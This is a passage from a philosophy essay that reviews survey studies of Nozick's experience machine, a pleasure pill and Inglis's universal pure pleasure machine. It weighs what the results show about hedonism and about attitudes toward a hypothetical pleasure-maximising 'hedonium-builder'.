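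Removing distracting details from Nozick's story raised the share of students who favoured the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger raised it by another 12, and splitting the stranger's past between machine and reality added 12 more. In the final version, 54.5% of about 80 students chose the machine for the stranger. With so few students, the true figure could easily be below half. Weijers concluded only that the scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which our well-being depends only on how life feels from the inside.

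In an earlier version of the Boris story, people in the machine still make autonomous decisions, while in the 2014 version they only feel as if they do. Support for the machine among students was 60% in the earlier survey, only slightly higher than in the later one. If actually doing things mattered to people as much as Nozick thought, this change should have reduced support a lot.

Rach Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, makes two objections to this research. De Brigard's reversal doesn't remove status quo bias, because the machine is now the status quo and the bias favours it. Weijers avoids that problem, but Boris, the character in his scenario, has far more pleasure in the machine than outside it. Students who chose the machine for him may have thought that reality is good for a person but that so much extra pleasure outweighs it. A prisoner in constant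 agony could choose the machine for the same reason.

This would also explain De Brigard's results. If people value both pleasure and reality, but pleasure more, we would expect most to avoid the prison and find Monaco much more tempting.

Cosker-Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be exactly as happy, for exactly as long, whichever life he chose. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said that he should choose the real life. The other eight picked the machine for him, but seven of their explanations showed that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

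The survey didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a mistake that severely undermines the study. That seems too harsh, because if people had thought the lives equally good, about half of them should have ticked each box. Only one of the 73 said in their explanation that the choice made no difference.

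The encyclopedia's other objection is more serious. Suppose the diner is 95% sure that only pleasure matters. If the two lives contain the same amount of pleasure, she should still choose the real one, because she gives up no pleasure and reality might matter. Philosophers call this the freebie problem. Boris's real life might also do some good in the world, as Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue about similar stories, so people may prefer it on moral grounds even when asked what is best for him.

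So the 90% who chose reality probably include some who care about it very little. The original Boris survey has the opposite weakness, because it offers so much extra pleasure that even someone who cares about reality may choose the machine. We would learn more from a series of surveys in which the machine offered 5% more pleasure than reality, then 20%, then twice as much. The point at which people switched to the machine would show roughly how much they value reality.

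### A machine or a pill

A 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven varied how people would get the pleasure. In a short version of Nozick's thought experiment, 29% of people accepted the experience machine. When the researchers offered an experience pill instead, 53% accepted.

This seems to test the means of delivery, since a pill is much more familiar than a tank and electrodes. If so, it gives some support to the view that the source of a pleasure doesn't matter. Half the participants were willing to get pleasure from a pill, so many who refuse the machine can't be objecting to artificial pleasure itself.

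But the pill also involves no illusion. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it affects how people feel but not what they perceive, so it is more like cocaine than LSD. Someone who takes it still sees her real friends and goes to her real job. She might feel elated at a funeral, but she knows that it is a funeral. People may therefore prefer the pill either because there is no tank or because there is no illusion.

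A further survey could separate these explanations by offering a pill that creates the machine's whole imaginary world. If about half of people still accepted, the tank probably put people off the machine. If acceptance fell back to 29%, the illusion probably did.

Hindriks and Douven also tested whether people would take a pill that improves their overall functioning. The comparison is useful because the pill involves neither the tank nor the illusion, and it also helps people do things for themselves. But willingness to take it is weak evidence of how much people want pleasure, since someone could want to function better for the sake of her work or her children.

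### Bare pleasure for everyone

All these machines offer much besides pleasure. In Weijers's versions, the user still strives for goals and feels grief, or at least seems to, whereas a hedonium-builder would offer only pleasure.

Kelly Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, argues that even surveys in which a majority accepts a machine provide little evidence about hedonism, because Nozick's machine and its later variants offer a rich life with many opportunities. Users may still be able to pursue truth, beauty or philosophy. A mathematician in the machine could presumably prove a theorem, and the proof would be as sound as one written at her desk. She could accept the machine because she loves mathematics and treat the pleasure as a bonus. Many who chose the machine for Boris may also have had reasons other than pleasure.

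Inglis proposes a different thought experiment, the Universal Pure Pleasure Machine, which offers everyone pleasure and nothing else. Inglis reports experimental evidence that people widely reject it, and concludes that Nozick was right to assume that most people aren't satisfied with hedonism. In *The Universal Pure Pleasure Machine*, a talk at the University of Hong Kong, Inglis accepts that status quo bias and fear of technical faults distort reactions to Nozick's machine, but argues that the new one avoids these problems.

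Nozick's machine simulates a life with novels, friends and adventures, while the pure pleasure machine provides only the pleasure. If people accept the first and reject the second, they can't be objecting to being in a machine. They must want the experiences as well as the pleasure, even if the experiences are false. This goes against the simplest version of the no-difference argument, on which it doesn't matter what experiences a pleasure comes with.

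It also matters that everyone has a place in the machine. A hedonistic utilitarian should turn down a place in Nozick's machine if she could do more good outside it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, she might persuade two other people to plug in, and their two blissful lives would contain more pleasure than hers alone. A hedonium-builder would refuse for the same reason, since it couldn't build anything from inside the tank. So refusing Nozick's machine doesn't show that someone's goal differs from the builder's. But if everyone has a place, nobody is left outside to help, and the utilitarian has no obvious reason to refuse.

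Making the offer to everyone also removes some ordinary worries, because nobody would leave a husband behind or be the only person living in a dream. If most people still say no, duty and loneliness are probably not the main reasons.

People who refuse might still have reasons that a hedonist could accept. Inglis's subtitle is "Suicide or nirvana?", and someone who sees using the machine as suicide may not believe she would be there to enjoy it. Bramble has a similar worry about Nozick's machine, which has to make its users forget how they got there and might in effect replace them with someone else. As with Pearce's undifferentiated bliss, a diner who cared only about her own pleasure could refuse on those grounds, but the worry wouldn't affect the builder.

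People may also be unable to imagine bare pleasure and think of boredom instead, as they may when they consider the life of Crisp's oyster. Nozick's later remarks suggest a better explanation. He doubted that we want to feel constantly as we do in our happiest moments, because we also want to be moved by tragedy, understand nature and love people, and these experiences feel quite different from happiness. He also thought that most of us would prefer a life that gets steadily happier to one that gets steadily less happy, even if the total happiness were the same. A life of constant bliss could never get happier. If this is why people reject the machine, they do so partly because of what they want their experiences to be like, not only because they want contact with reality.

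People have apparently reacted in a similar way when only one person receives pleasure alone. In *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, Lukeprog describes asking people whether they would let scientists give them the greatest possible pleasure for the rest of a very long life, then launch them into deep space so that nobody could interfere. Most said no. This evidence is anecdotal, and some of them may have objected to being sent into space. But it suggests that people object to a life of pleasure alone even when the rest of humanity is unaffected.

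A reversal would test for status quo bias here too. Suppose every mind in the universe had always been in pure bliss, and we could wake them all to ordinary lives, with friends, novels, toothache and grief. Someone who rejects Inglis's machine because they think ordinary life is better should want to wake them. I suspect many people would hesitate, which would suggest that some of the opposition to the machine comes from attachment to what we already have.

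Inglis's machine is the closest any of these studies comes to hedonium, but it would change only the lives of people who already exist, while the builder could also create new minds out of rock and gas. Someone could refuse the machine on behalf of humanity and still not mind if a distant galaxy became blissful.

### A parent's choice

The ethics writer Alonzo Fyfe describes a parent who has to choose between two outcomes. In one, her child is safe, but she will believe that someone is torturing the child. In the other, someone is torturing the child, but she will believe that the child is safe.

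Most parents would presumably choose the safe child and the terrible belief. A parent who wanted only her own pleasure would choose the comforting belief. Fyfe's case is more vivid than Nozick's because the parent has to accept great suffering to get what she wants, rather than just give up some extra enjoyment.

The natural explanation of the parent's choice is that she wants her child to be safe. A psychological hedonist can reply that she can't bear the thought of condemning her child, and chooses whatever spares her that horror. People do sometimes put immediate feelings ahead of later ones, as when they avoid the dentist. But it would be odd to choose years of anguish to avoid a moment's guilt, especially if she knew she would forget making the choice.

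Fyfe's case therefore shows that people care about more than their own pleasure, but not that they care about anything besides pleasure and pain. The hedonium-builder counts the child's pain too. If the torture would hurt the child more than the false belief would hurt the parent, and nothing else was at stake, the builder would make the same choice as the parent.

To test that, the child has to feel equally good either way. Nozick gives such a case in his 1989 discussion, asking whether we would wish our children a life of great satisfaction that depended on deceptions they never discovered. Their friends would secretly laugh at their art, their partners would be unfaithful, and their children would detest them. Few parents would want this for a child, however happy the child felt. The builder would object only if the deception reduced someone's pleasure.

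### From people's answers to what is valuable

Even if most people would refuse every one of these machines, it wouldn't follow that hedonism is false, because most people could be wrong about what is good for them. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, set out what may be the best version of the argument from people's answers. Although a life in the machine would feel much better than a life in reality, most reasonable people report that they prefer reality, even when told to ignore their duties to others. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake, and the best explanation of that may be that reality really is valuable.

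Each step depends on there being no better explanation, and the surveys provide several. Students worry about faults in the machine, miss their mothers and prefer what they know. In *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us about hedonism?*, Rawlette (2010) adds an explanation that a hedonist can accept. In the real world, people may get more pleasure by treating things other than pleasure as ends in themselves, as Sidgwick's game-player treats winning. If so, we would have a hedonistic reason to regard friendship and truth as good in themselves, and we would naturally refuse a machine that took them away.

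This makes the refusals weaker evidence against hedonism. But it isn't a reason to believe hedonism, and it implies that people have come to want things other than pleasure.

Some philosophers reply that surveys of students don't matter much, because trained philosophers are better at judging imaginary cases. Guido Löhr tested this in *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2018). Philosophers gave inconsistent answers to different versions of the machine, and were only slightly more consistent than other people. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others gave reasons that ignored or exaggerated part of the story. One philosopher mentioned being unable to ignore "my husband and son", although the scenario had ruled out such considerations. Deciding which reasons count as mistakes takes some judgement, but these results don't support the idea that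 philosophers can set distractions aside.

The surveys are better evidence about what people want than about what is valuable, because inferring what people want requires fewer assumptions. If someone understands the offer, believes that the machine would give her more pleasure, and still turns it down, she probably wants something besides her own pleasure. But people may not do what they say they would. Smith argues that survey respondents can't put themselves in the position of someone who really has to decide. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a detached answer may be more rational. That reply is useful for working out what is good for people, but it doesn't help us predict what they would choose with the machine in front of them. A smoker may sincerely say in a survey that she would never touch another cigarette, then smoke one when it is offered.

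### Whether any study includes a maximiser

The table below groups the main comparisons by what changes between offers. The percentages show the share of people who favoured the machine or pill.

| Comparison | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's machine and the experience pill | Means of delivery, but also contact with the world | 29% and 53% |
| Boris happier in the machine, and Boris equally happy either way | Amount of pleasure | 54.5% and 10% |
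| Family outside the machine, and family already in machines | Relationships | 42% and 68% |
| A rich life in a machine, and Inglis's machine | Object, but also how many people receive it | About half accept some rich versions; people widely reject bare pleasure |
| Fyfe's two outcomes | The parent's feelings against the child's | A thought experiment, with no survey figures |

In all these cases, people choose an outcome for themselves, a stranger, a child or everyone. None of the comparisons varies whether the agent providing the pleasure is a maximiser. Nozick's 1989 machines come from "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy", who seem content to wait for people to accept. Inglis's machine includes everyone, but even that differs from an agent that would go on to look for more minds to fill with pleasure.

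These surveys therefore don't show whether people who dislike the idea of hedonium dislike the bare pleasure or the agent that never stops making it. A researcher could describe the same planet of blissful minds to two groups, telling one that the planet's makers wanted only one such planet and then turned to other things, and the other that the makers would convert every lifeless planet they could reach. If both groups disliked the planet equally, the pleasure itself would probably be the problem. If the second group disliked it much more, many of them might object only to the plan to convert more planets.
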